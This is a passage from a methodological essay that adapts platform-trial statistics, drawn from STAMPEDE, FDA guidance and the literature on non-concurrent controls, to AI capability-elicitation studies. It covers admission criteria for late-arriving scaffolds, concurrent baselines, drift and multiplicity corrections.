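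The investigators began formal discussions with Janssen in March 2010. In July the trial's main funder, Cancer Research UK, organised a scientific review of the proposed amendment, which was conditional on successful negotiations and on good results from Janssen's own trial. The investigators and Janssen then spent months on the dose, drug supply, safety reporting and contracts. Janssen published its trial results in April 2011, which showed that abiraterone extended survival by about four months.

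STAMPEDE's steering committee reviewed the new protocol in August 2011, and late that month the investigators submitted it to the ethics committee and the drug regulator as an amendment. The ethics committee responded favourably in September and the regulator approved it in October, both without asking for changes. Hospitals then had 35 days to get local approval, and the first got it within a week.

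The abiraterone arm opened on 15 November 2011, when 83 of 104 sites had their approvals. The others had to stop recruiting until they were ready, because all the arms shared one control group and one randomisation system. Six patients joined the trial that day. The investigators had closed two arms containing the drug celecoxib that April, which left three of the original arms besides control. For every seven patients, the system now assigned two to control, two to abiraterone and one to each of those three arms. By the end of January 2012, 53 men had joined the abiraterone arm.

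The investigators said it took 18 months to get from the first idea to the first patient, although it took 20 months from the start of formal discussions with Janssen. The arm opened less than four months after the protocol was signed off. Administration cost tens of thousands of pounds, excluding the drug, and the investigators believed a new trial would have cost far more. They estimated the cost of a later radiotherapy arm at about 60% of that of a separate trial.

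The savings in time and money are estimates by the people who designed the trial, but the evidence on recruitment is more concrete. Schiavone and colleagues report that the original trial took five years to reach 80 centres that had each recruited at least one patient, while each of the first four added comparisons passed 80 within three to four months. Part of this gap arose because the investigators deliberately opened few centres in the original trial's first 18 months.

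### An admission test for elicitation methods

*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) lists the criteria that STAMPEDE used for new arms. A proposal needed a sound biological rationale, compelling evidence that the treatment was active, enthusiastic investigators and independent peer review as strict as for a new trial. A drug also had to be licensed or close to it, and its manufacturer had to be willing to contribute. The research question had to still matter when the results arrived, and the new arm was not allowed to stop the existing arms from finishing. STAMPEDE met this condition easily because it was recruiting about 700 patients a year and had planned for 500.

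The list had grown by 2019, when Schiavone and colleagues included secured funding and a requirement that a treatment differ as much as possible from the trial's past, present and future treatments. The investigators did not think this ruled out combinations, since one added arm gave abiraterone together with another drug, enzalutamide.

An evaluator could turn these criteria into five conditions for a new elicitation method:

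1. There is a specific reason to expect a gain on this model and these tasks.
2. A pilot on development tasks shows that the method runs properly and may help.
3. The method works differently from those already in the study.
4. The builders have frozen its specification.
5. The budget covers the new method, its extra baseline runs and every comparison under way.

The best reason to expect a gain from a method is that it would fix a failure that appears repeatedly in the model's transcripts. A published gain on another model is weaker evidence because methods transfer poorly between models.

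The pilot should be easy to pass, and the evaluator should reject a method on its pilot score only if that score is very low. Suppose a method raises the true success rate from 40% to 50%, and the evaluator attempts each of 20 development tasks once with the method and once with the baseline. If the attempts are independent, the method will score below the baseline about a fifth of the time. A small pilot is therefore a poor way to choose between methods that work, though it can expose crashes, misread instructions and unexpected costs.

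A near-copy of an existing method takes as many resources to test as a new idea and is less likely to solve anything new. To check for this, the evaluator can list the development tasks that each method solves. If the new method solves only tasks that another method already solves, it probably adds little to the maximum.

A frozen specification includes the code, the prompts, the tools, the token budget and the rule for ending an attempt. If the scaffold is a commercial product that updates itself, the evaluator has to keep it at one version. Builders may improve their method later, but the improved version counts as a new proposal.

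The budget condition protects the comparisons the evaluator has already promised to finish. The budget includes engineers' time and access to the model as well as money, because either may run out before the money does.

STAMPEDE required drugs to have a licence because its investigators thought that results for a drug with no licensed use would be of limited value. An evaluator can apply a looser version of this requirement by rejecting any method that no plausible attacker could build or afford.

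A ceiling claim covers only the methods tested, so when in doubt the evaluator should admit methods that take few resources to test, and should list every refused method next to the claim.

### Two proposals

Suppose an evaluator has 80 hacking tasks, half of them held out, and plans five attempts at each held-out task. At $10 per attempt, each arm costs $2,000. The study has three arms: a baseline, a method that makes several separate attempts within each token budget and submits the best, and a planning scaffold. Together they take $6,000 of a $12,000 budget, leaving $6,000 for later methods. Two proposals arrive in the second week.

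One proposed method is a scaffold that lets the model keep notes and reminds it to reread them. In many of the failed development runs, the evaluator found that the model had forgotten a password or an address it discovered hours earlier. No existing method changes what the model remembers. In a pilot on 20 development tasks, the scaffold solves nine and the baseline solves six. Three of the nine are tasks that no method in the study had solved before. The builders supply a version that won't change during the study. Running it costs $2,000, and fresh baseline runs cost another $2,000. On this basis, the evaluator admits the scaffold.

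The other proposal is a debate among five copies of the model. Its builders cite a paper in which debate beat a single call to a different model by eight points, but the paper did not compare debate with separate attempts that used as many tokens. In the pilot, debate solves ten of the 20 tasks, one more than the note-taking scaffold, but the method that picks the best of several attempts had already solved all ten. Debate also costs four times as much per attempt, so its held-out runs alone would cost $8,000. The evaluator rejects debate despite its higher pilot score because it fails the conditions on mechanism and budget, and because the reason for expecting a gain is weak.

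The builders could reapply after the refusal with a version of debate that fits the standard token budget, along with evidence that it beats separate attempts given the same budget. Until then, the evaluator lists debate as a method the study did not test on held-out tasks.

If an evaluator decided on each proposal as it arrived, an early one of modest value could use up the money for a better one a week later. STAMPEDE's investigators ranked their candidate questions together in September 2011. An evaluator could similarly rank proposals together on fixed dates, perhaps every two weeks.

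### What AISI and METR already require

AISI's elicitation protocol dates from July 2025, and AISI had listed no newer version by late October 2026. The protocol partly overlaps with the admission test. AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test data from leaking into development. They must also fix egregious failures, try the prompting techniques that could help, and report both negative and positive results. AISI's published account of the protocol has no rule for a method that arrives after the experiment has begun. Elsewhere, AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time, but these are new studies, not additions to one under way.

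METR's elicitation guidelines are from 2024, and METR's list of updates to November 2026 shows no replacement. METR described them as informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by them. They tell evaluators to start with the best available scaffold and some basic fine-tuning, and then to find out why the model still fails. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs, have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Evaluators should fix them even when they first appear on the test tasks.
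- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development tasks but leave any that remain in the test.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may do harm elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but a model that checks less may make more mistakes. Evaluators may either fix these during the test or work on them only in development.

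METR's guidelines set no procedure for a method that arrives midway through an evaluation, but they imply how to treat one. If a new technique only stops refusals or fixes a bug, the evaluator can apply it as a correction and rerun the affected tasks. A new way of planning or remembering addresses real failures, so the evaluator has to try it on the development tasks first. In an open study, such a method enters as a new arm.

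The evaluators must also declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR expects them to rule out only known approaches that would predictably produce a large gain, not every idea another team might try. A strong scaffold published during the study could make the declaration false, so the evaluators have a reason to test it. The guidelines do not specify how to compare it with the methods already tested.

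In its July 2026 guidance, which is newer than either document, NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the results. The guidance, too, gives no procedure for admitting a late method. It does not cover evaluations of AI agents, although NAAIMES says that many of the practices apply to them. For agents, NAAIMES refers readers to METR's 2024 protocol and to a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which invited comments on it in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network is due to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

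### Whether formal admission is too slow

STAMPEDE's investigators expected a new comparison to take at least a year to develop and open, whereas METR designed its whole 2024 evaluation to take a small team about a month. STAMPEDE's admission process would be too slow for an AI evaluation, because the model would probably be obsolete before the new method started.

Most of that year, however, is spent on tasks that an elicitation study doesn't have, such as packaging tablets and training hospital pharmacists. Schiavone and colleagues report that choosing a company to supply the drugs for the enzalutamide and abiraterone arm took more than 200 days. For abiraterone alone, approvals took about 11 weeks, from submission of the amendment to the ethics committee and the regulator in late August 2011 to the last hospital approvals before opening in mid-November. Contracts might still delay an evaluator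 if the owner of a private scaffold wants a confidentiality agreement.

Piloting and specification do carry over. Someone has to install the new scaffold, run it on development tasks, read the failures and decide which of them are bugs. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, detecting and correcting a model's failures during testing may take a lot of labour. The whole process might take a few days for a scaffold that works at once, weeks for one that needs tuning, and longer for fine-tuning. But an evaluator who admitted methods informally would have to do nearly all of this work too, or risk mistaking a bug for a limit of the model. The formal part, a short appendix and a decision, might add a day.

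Competition for staff is another source of delay in both platform trials and AI evaluations. Schiavone and colleagues found that the main difficulty was adding a comparison while the team was still running the others. In FOCUS4, the team came under pressure because the first analysis of one of the original comparisons was due shortly after a new comparison opened. A small evaluation team could easily face the same problem if a new scaffold arrives in the week the team has to check the baseline results.

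STAMPEDE's investigators saved time by doing steps in parallel. They obtained a conditional scientific review before Janssen published its results, and began training hospital staff before the regulator approved the arm. An evaluator could likewise reserve money and computing time for a promising method while its pilot is still running, and release them if the pilot fails.

A fixed deadline limits how late a method can join. If an evaluator must report after four weeks and needs one week for held-out runs and another to check and analyse them, a method has to pass the admission test by the end of the second week. A proposal that arrives on day 12 and needs a three-day pilot is too late. The evaluator reports it as untested and can include it in the next evaluation.

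## Choosing the control for a method that arrives late

An evaluator who admits a method partway through a study has baseline results from earlier weeks. Reusing them would save money, but any drift since then would look like an effect of the new method.

A ceiling claim needs a good baseline, even though the highest score in a study doesn't depend on one. A late method may score higher because it works. But the company hosting the model may also have changed it, so that the score belongs to a different model, or the automated grader may have become more lenient, so that some of the successes are false. In the last two cases, a baseline run at the same time would probably rise too, which would alert the evaluator.

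### The bias from pooling old and new controls

Trials usually compare a late arm only with concurrent controls. STAMPEDE had been recruiting control patients for six years when its abiraterone arm opened, but its investigators planned to compare abiraterone only with control patients who joined after that date. Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, give several reasons outcomes drift over time: staff get better at running the trial, different kinds of patients enter, and usual care improves.

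The bias from pooling all the controls is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of control results that are old, and let d be the drift, meaning the control arm's current success rate minus its old one. The pooled control rate is then lower than the current rate by w × d, so the new arm's apparent effect is too high by

bias = w × d

Suppose the baseline succeeded in 30% of 200 old attempts and 40% of 100 new ones. A new method that adds nothing also succeeds in 40% of 100 attempts. The pooled baseline has 100 successes in 300 attempts, or 33.3%, so the method appears to add 6.7 points. The formula also gives 6.7 points, since two-thirds of the baseline results are old and the drift is 10 points. If the drift were downwards, for example because some websites the tasks rely on had closed, pooling would hide a real gain.

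Using only the concurrent controls gives the correct answer of zero on average, but with more noise. If the attempts are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 6.9 points with the 100 concurrent attempts and 5.6 points with all 300. The root mean squared error, √(bias² + standard error²), accounts for both bias and noise. It is 8.7 points for pooling and 6.9 for concurrent controls, so pooling is worse here.

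Pooling would have the smaller total error if the drift were less than about 6 points, but it would still produce too many false positives. A test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate would have one of about 11% at a drift of 6 points and about 22% at 10 points. More data would make this worse. At a drift of 10 points, ten times as many attempts in every group would shrink the random error by two-thirds but leave the false gain at 6.7 points, and the useless method would test as better about 96% of the time.

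Lee and Wason found the same pattern in simulated trials with 550 control patients, where a new arm joined after a quarter, half or three-quarters of them had enrolled. When the outcome rose suddenly by 8% of a standard deviation as the new arm opened, the bias was up to 6% of a standard deviation, as the formula predicts when three-quarters of the controls are old. A gradual rise to the same level caused at most half that bias. Pooling kept the false-positive rate close to its intended level only when the drift was below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. For a success rate of 40%, that is about a quarter of a percentage point, far too small for most evaluators to detect.

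### Adjusting for the period

A statistician can use old controls without assuming that nothing has changed. The usual way is a regression, a model that estimates several influences on a result at once. It divides the study into periods, with a new one whenever an arm opens or closes, and gives each period its own term:

expected result = starting level + effect of the arm + effect of the period

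To learn anything about the new arm from the old controls, the model needs another arm that ran in both periods. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials with an interim analysis*, show what the regression does when there is one such arm. It estimates the current control rate as

(1 − ρ) × C₂ + ρ × (C₁ + M₂ − M₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the control's results in the old and new periods, and M₁ and M₂ are the existing arm's. The regression updates the old control result by however much the existing arm has changed, then averages it with the new control result. The weight on the old controls is

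ρ = (1/n_C2) / (1/n_C1 + 1/n_C2 + 1/n_M1 + 1/n_M2)

where each n is the number of results in that group.

Suppose the study above also has an existing method, which succeeded in 45% of 200 old attempts and 55% of 100 new ones. Its success rate rose by 10 points, so the regression raises the old baseline from 30% to 40%. This matches the new baseline, and the useless method correctly shows no gain. The weight ρ is one-third, and the 200 old baseline attempts improve the precision of the baseline estimate as much as 50 more new ones would, bringing the total from 100 to the equivalent of 150. If no existing method had run in both periods, the old attempts would not improve the estimate.

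Lee and Wason likewise found that adjusting for the period removed the bias but gave results close to those from concurrent controls alone. They also tried a model in which outcomes change linearly over time. This worked well when drift was gradual, but a sudden change of 8% of a standard deviation left a bias of up to 3.8%. Software updates tend to cause sudden changes, so an evaluator should use a separate term for each period instead of a linear trend.

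The regression assumes that each arm's effect stays constant over time, meaning that drift raises or lowers every arm equally. Viele (2024), in *Comments on the draft FDA master protocol guidance*, points out that anyone who writes "the treatment effect" in a protocol is making this assumption. It is probably less safe for elicitation methods than for drugs. Suppose a search tool improves, raising the existing method, which searches a great deal, by 22 points and the baseline by 10. The regression then raises the old baseline to 52% and estimates the current baseline at 44%, so the useless method, still at 40%, appears to do harm. Effects measured in percentage points also cannot stay constant near the top of the scale, because a method that already succeeds 95% of the time cannot gain another 10 points.

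Dropping an existing arm can cause bias even without drift. Krotka and colleagues studied a trial that may stop its first arm for poor results just as a second arm opens. The regression uses the old controls only if the first arm continues. That is more likely when the old controls happened to do badly, so the second arm's effect looks too large. With 150 results per arm in each period, a success rate near 40% and an even chance of stopping, their formula gives a false gain of about 1 percentage point when the first arm continues. Stopping an arm early for good results has the opposite effect. Their correction removes most of the bias but also some of the added precision.

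### When concurrent controls are also biased

Bofill Roig and colleagues warn that a comparison using only concurrent controls can still be biased if outcomes drift and the trial changes the proportion of patients it assigns to each arm.

Suppose a useless method and the baseline both succeed 30% of the time in the first period and 40% in the second. The evaluator makes these attempts:

| | First period | Second period | Overall success rate |
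|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 attempts at 30% | 100 attempts at 40% | 33.3% |
| Useless method | 100 attempts at 30% | 200 attempts at 40% | 36.7% |

The method appears to add 3.3 points because more of its attempts came from the easier period. The solution is to calculate the difference within each period, which is zero both times, and average the two. The FDA recommends either this kind of analysis or one that weights each patient by the probability of their assignment.

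The problem arises easily in a platform trial because the most efficient ratio of control to drug patients changes whenever an arm joins or leaves. Viele notes that correcting for the problem also requires the treatment effects to be constant, which is one reason some companies prefer to assign equal numbers of patients to every arm.

If a method's effect itself changes between periods, the evaluator also has to decide which average to report. Bofill Roig and colleagues show that the average effect over every patient who could have received a treatment can differ from the average over the final period alone. The final-period estimate is noisier because it includes fewer patients, but it is closer to the method's effect under current conditions, which is what an evaluator usually wants.

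### The regulators' position and the case for older controls

FDA's revised draft of June 2026 recommends that the main comparison for a drug use only "concurrently eligible" controls, meaning patients who joined the control arm while the drug was available and who could have received it. If a drug is unsafe for people with poor kidney function, for example, its comparison should leave out control patients with that condition, even if they joined while the drug was available. An elicitation study needs a similar rule for tasks. If a scaffold needs internet access and a quarter of the tasks run offline, the evaluator should measure the scaffold's effect on the other three-quarters.

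FDA accepts that older controls may be justified in rare circumstances, such as an exploratory trial or a trial in a rare disease. The company has to agree on this with FDA before the trial starts. Otherwise it could decide to include the older controls after seeing that they had done badly, which would make its drug look better. FDA also suggests repeating the analysis with only the concurrent controls, to see how much the older ones affect the result.

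Viele, a statistician at Berry Consultants, is more favourable to older controls. He argues that regulators sometimes accept historical data from other trials, which requires stronger assumptions than using earlier patients from the same trial. In *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols* (2026), he prefers to include old controls through a regression with period terms, because it needs only the differences between arms to have stayed the same. Methods that treat old controls as historical data work well only if the control arm's success rate has stayed about the same. But he sees old controls as a supplement to new ones, and would almost never assign fewer new patients to the control arm because old results were available.

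Some platform trials use older controls. *Use of Non-concurrent Common Control in Master Protocols in Oncology Trials* (Sridhara, Marchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that I-SPY 2 has included them with a model that smooths changes over time. The paper also describes a 2020 discussion among regulators, academics and drug companies. Some participants worried about information leaking from finished comparisons, because people proposing a new drug may already know from a trial's published early results that the old controls did badly. The participants thought regulators were unlikely to accept a claim based on old controls for a common disease, but might accept one for a rare disease whose usual care had not changed for a long time.

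D'Alessandro, Adhikari and Santacatterina (2026), in *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls*, studied an analysis that combines two models and gives reliable estimates if either is correct. They found that when a patient's entry date determines which treatments are available, adding old controls to this analysis brings essentially no gain in precision in large samples. They recommend using only concurrent controls unless there are credible reasons to think the old controls are comparable. FDA has yet to settle the details of its own advice. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*, reports that a drug industry association has asked the agency for more guidance on assessing drift and on how much to rely on old data.

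The argument for using older controls is strongest when new ones are hard to find, as in trials for a rare disease. It is much weaker when an evaluator can buy another baseline attempt for about $10.

### Running the baseline again

When a new method arrives, an evaluator can usually get concurrent controls by rerunning the baseline on the same tasks with the same model snapshot. The evaluator should run the baseline and the new method over the same days, in random order, with the same number of attempts at each task.

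The analysis then compares the two task by task. If the new method succeeds in four of five attempts at a task and the baseline in two of five, the difference for that task is 40 points. The estimated effect is the average of these differences across all n tasks, and its standard error is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. As with the mammograms, this removes much of the variation between easy and hard tasks.

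The hacking study in the previous section had 40 held-out tasks with five attempts at each. Suppose the baseline averages 40% on these tasks and the note-taking scaffold averages 50%. Scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.7, meaning that mostly the same tasks are hard for both. If the evaluator ignores this pairing, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +25 points. If the evaluator compares the methods task by task, it runs from about +2 to +18. Reusing the old baseline could save $2,000, but the evaluator would have to trust that nothing had changed. The saving per method is smaller if several methods join on the same date, because they can share the fresh baseline.

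The old baseline results are still useful for measuring drift, but it is safer to use the fresh results for the main comparison and report the pooled figure separately. Sridhara and colleagues report that in trials, pooling old and fresh results when a check finds no clear difference between them does little harm if drift is absent or very large, but raises the false-positive rate if drift is moderate, because the check often misses it. In the hacking example, a comparison of the two baselines would miss a 5-point drift about three times in four.

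### What can still drift

A model snapshot does not age as a patient does, but the things around it can change:

| Source of drift | What may happen | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider changes the model or its settings without notice | Repeat a fixed set of test prompts every day, or run the model on the evaluator's own computers if its weights are available |
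| Tools | A software update breaks a task or makes it easier | Store a complete copy of the software and use it for every run |
| Live websites | Pages disappear, block automated visitors or publish the answers | Save copies of the pages, or run the baseline and the new method on the same days |
| Automated grader | The model that marks the answers changes | Keep every transcript and mark them all again with one version |
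| Speed of the service | A slow connection leaves less time to work on the task | Limit each attempt by tokens instead of minutes |

Grader drift is the easiest to correct afterwards, since the evaluator can grade old and new transcripts together without running the model again. Changes to a hosted model are harder to correct because the evaluator may be unable to restore the earlier version.

A fresh baseline protects the comparison only against changes that affect both methods. If a website starts to block automated visitors, a scaffold that browses the web may fail while a baseline without a browser is unaffected, which would make the scaffold look worse than it is. The evaluator has to read the transcripts of failed runs, as well as compare the scores, to find such problems.

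Sometimes the developer withdraws the snapshot before the study ends. The evaluator should ask at the outset how long the snapshot will be available and, if possible, get a commitment to keep it available for the whole study. If the developer announces a withdrawal date, the evaluator can bring forward the remaining runs and prioritize methods that have already passed the admission test. Extra baseline runs are less useful then, because methods that arrive after the withdrawal cannot be run on the old snapshot.

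Once the model snapshot is no longer available, the evaluator should close the comparisons made on it and list any later method as untested on that model. Comparing the new method's results on a replacement model with the old baseline would mix the effect of the method with the effect of changing the model. A replacement needs its own baseline, even if the developer describes the update as minor.

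### Studies with human participants

Evaluators cannot rerun the control at will when they are measuring how much a model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

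Suppose a much better model had come out halfway through such a trial. The researchers could not restart the existing control group with it, because people who have practised the techniques are no longer novices. They would need new participants for the new arm, and new controls too, because drift could bias a comparison with the earlier control group. The newcomers might have more experience with AI, and the laboratory staff might have become better at giving instructions. If the original trial had about 76 people in each arm, a late arm of the same size with equally many concurrent controls would require about 152 new people, or fewer if some of the original controls had yet to join. In this setting, the methods that trials use to share controls and adjust for periods are worth their complexity.

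Even a concurrent, randomised control can fail if people no longer want to be in it. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment that August and has since explained why its results are unreliable (METR, 2026). Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first experiment, submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

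The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the true benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people. Other developers left tasks unfinished after learning they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it.

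These losses differ from drift because METR collected the results with and without AI over the same months. Concurrent controls keep a comparison fair only if people enter and stay in both conditions equally readily. The FDA raises a similar concern about trials that assign a patient to one drug's part of the trial before asking for consent to that drug. Patients who agree to one drug may differ from those who agree to another, so the trial cannot safely combine the controls from different drugs' parts.

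METR is considering several new designs. A shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. If the researchers chose the tasks, developers could not hold back the ones most suited to AI. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce this problem, but it would make recruitment more biased and the estimates less precise. METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI and to keep testing AI agents working on tasks alone.

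Researchers could also change the control in an elicitation study. People who refuse to work without AI might agree to use their current tools while others try a new scaffold. The study would then measure what the new scaffold adds to current practice instead of the total effect of AI.

### When the control itself has to change

Medical researchers face the same choice when standard care improves during a trial. STAMPEDE at first encouraged radiotherapy for men whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes or elsewhere, then required it from November 2011. The change applied to all the arms, because STAMPEDE adds each new treatment to standard care. The original arms and their controls both included patients from before and after the change. But abiraterone joined the trial that same month, so its comparison would have been unfair if it had included earlier control patients, some of whom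 had not had radiotherapy.

A trial can also make one of its own successful treatments the new control. The FDA advises companies to consult it first, because the change can alter the question the trial is designed to answer and the number of patients needed. A drug that was being compared with a placebo may now have to be shown to be better than an effective treatment, or not much worse.

The investigators must also decide whether to keep the results from before the control changed. Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2023), in *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm*, found that keeping them can make it harder to discover a better treatment. Those results put the remaining treatments at a disadvantage, because the new control was chosen for its good early results, which were probably due in part to luck, and the remaining treatments had not done well enough to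 be chosen. For trials in which all the arms start together and only one stage remains, Greenstreet and colleagues proved that, under ordinary stopping rules, keeping the old results never improves a remaining treatment's chance of beating the new control. There are exceptions in longer trials, and they have no such proof for arms that join late.

An evaluator has a good reason to raise the baseline when a tested method clearly beats it at a similar cost and people have started building new methods on that one. If the note-taking scaffold becomes the usual starting point, a new method that beats only the original baseline may add nothing to the scaffold. The evaluator should also raise the baseline if it fails for a trivial reason, such as a missing tool, because almost any new method would look impressive by comparison.

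The master protocol should state these conditions in advance and allow the change only on a date when new methods join. From then on, the evaluator should compare new methods with fresh runs of the promoted method, not with the results that led to its promotion.

The original baseline should keep running beside the new one. This gives every method in the study a common reference, including those tested before the baseline changed, and lets the evaluator check whether drift affects different methods equally. Suppose the original baseline scored 40% and the note-taking scaffold 50% when the scaffold was promoted. If they later score 45% and 55%, both have risen by 5 points and the scaffold's effect is unchanged, so adjusting for the period is reasonable. If the original baseline still scores 40% but the scaffold now scores 55%, the drift has helped only the scaffold, and a regression that assumes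 constant effects could give the wrong answer.

The original can run with fewer attempts once it is no longer the main comparison. In the hacking study, running it twice on each of the 40 held-out tasks would cost $800 every time new methods join, compared with $2,000 for a full run.

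## Error rates when the list of methods keeps growing

A fresh baseline makes the comparison fair for one late method. But each method tested adds another chance that a useless method will look good by luck, and in an open study nobody knows at the start how many methods there will be.

Trials often test only whether a drug is better than the control, and allow a 2.5% chance of a false positive for each drug, called the pairwise error rate. If a trial tests two useless drugs independently, the chance that at least one of them passes, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%.

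### When two comparisons share a baseline

Two tests are not independent if they share a control arm. Control patients who happen to do badly make both drugs look good, and control patients who happen to do well make both look poor. Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020), in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, worked out how strong this link is when one of the drugs joins late. If both drugs have the same allocation ratio, the correlation between the two test results is

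ρ = A/(A + 1) × n₀,₁₂/n₀

Here A is the allocation ratio, the number of patients on each drug for every control patient. Each comparison uses n₀ control patients, and the two comparisons share n₀,₁₂ of them. In trials that measure survival, n₀ and n₀,₁₂ are numbers of deaths in the control arm instead of numbers of patients.

Suppose an evaluator makes 200 attempts with each of two methods and compares each method with 200 baseline attempts, so that A is 1. The correlation between the two comparisons is 0.5 if they share all 200 baseline attempts, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if they share only 60, and zero if they share none.

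Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 50,000 trials for each of several entry dates, testing each of two drugs at the 2.5% significance level. With equal numbers in every arm, the family-wise error rate was 4.5% when the drugs started together and shared every control patient. It was 4.7% when they shared about 70% of the control deaths, and just under 5% when they shared almost none. The entry date therefore makes little difference, whereas a third independent test raises the rate from 4.9% to 7.3%.

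The overlap in a real platform trial can be small. STAMPEDE's late comparison for abiraterone needed 267 control deaths, and the investigators expected it to share only 77 of them with the original comparisons. The correlation between this comparison and the original ones was 0.12, and for the next arm, which opened in January 2013, it was 0.01. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues suggest treating comparisons as independent when the correlation is below about 0.3.

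The formula leaves out a link between elicitation methods that drugs do not have, which is that the methods are tested on the same tasks. Two scaffolds that plan in similar ways may both happen to suit the 40 held-out tasks better than they suit hacking in general. Fresh baseline runs would not change this, so similar methods can succeed or fail together even when they share no baseline attempts.

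Results that move together make a single false positive less likely but several at once more likely. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023), in a simulation study also titled *Platform trials*, compared three useless drugs under a shared control and under separate ones. They put 150 patients in each arm and tested in both directions at 5%:

| False positives | Shared control | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|
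| At least one | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| At least two | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Average number per trial | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If three new methods all beat the same baseline runs in the same week, the evaluator should suspect the baseline. Rerunning the baseline would cost $2,000 in the hacking study, which is less than following up three methods that may do nothing. A larger baseline from the start also makes such clusters less common, which is one reason the FDA suggests putting more patients in the control arm than in any single drug arm.

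### Which error rate to control

Statisticians agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which rate a trial should control. STAMPEDE controls only the pairwise rate, at 2.5%, on the grounds that each arm is meant to answer a different question. If two research groups tested two drugs in separate trials, nobody would expect either group to adopt a stricter threshold because of the other's work. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, several of whom work on STAMPEDE, think it makes no sense to require one just because the drugs share a protocol.

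RAMPART, a trial for people who have had surgery for kidney cancer, opened in 2018 with two treatments and a control group under active monitoring. Its investigators expected to add a third treatment at least two years later. A condition set during reviews of the design required the family-wise rate to stay at 2.5% whether or not the third treatment arrived. The investigators' simulations showed that a threshold of 0.97% for each comparison would achieve this. That is slightly looser than the 0.83% from splitting 2.5% equally among three tests, because the first two treatments share many control patients. If the third treatment never joins, the first two can each use 1.5%, and their final analyses would come about ten and four months sooner, respectively.

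In the case behind Nguyen, Hees and Hofner's simulation, three companies wanted to test one drug each against a common control group. They told the European Medicines Agency (EMA) that they were sharing a protocol only for logistical reasons and that each result should count as a separate trial. The EMA asked them to control the error rate across all three drugs, because decisions that rest on the same control patients are not independent.

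Correcting for multiple comparisons can cancel the benefit of sharing a control group. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with 600 patients in total and five or more drugs, a trial with a shared control and the simplest correction, which splits the error rate equally among the comparisons, had no more power than a trial with separate controls and no correction.

In its June 2026 draft, the FDA generally does not recommend a correction across different drugs. It gives the same reason as STAMPEDE's statisticians and adds that testing the drugs in one trial rather than in separate trials does not change the expected number of false positives. Twenty tests of useless drugs at the 2.5% level produce half a false positive on average in either case. The main exception is for closely related treatments, such as several doses of one drug. A company must still correct for the extra chances of a false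 positive when it measures one drug on several outcomes.

International guidance adds little on this question. The draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from ICH, the council that coordinates drug regulators' requirements, covers changes that investigators plan before a trial and base on its interim results. It excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, so it would not cover adding a treatment only because another group published a promising result. E20 was apparently still a draft after the council's June 2026 meeting, since the final guideline that Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists from that meeting is on good clinical practice. The council planned to meet again that November, so anyone citing the draft may need to check for a later version.

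The distinction between related and unrelated treatments applies well to elicitation. Five versions of a planning scaffold with different prompts resemble five doses of one drug. If the evaluator will announce that "the planning scaffold works" when any of the five beats the baseline, there are five chances of a false positive, and the evaluator should correct for them. A planning scaffold and a fine-tuned model are more like two different drugs, and testing one does not weaken the evidence for the other.

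The protocol should also name one main outcome for the comparison with the baseline, or divide the 2.5% among several. Otherwise, a builder whose method fails on the overall score may point out that it did well on the hardest ten tasks, or that it solved the most tasks at least once.

### An open-ended list

Pairwise control leaves an obvious problem in a long study. If an evaluator tests 20 useless methods independently at 2.5%, the chance that at least one appears to beat the baseline is

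1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

If all 20 methods were compared with the same set of baseline runs, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 21%, but false positives would more often occur together.

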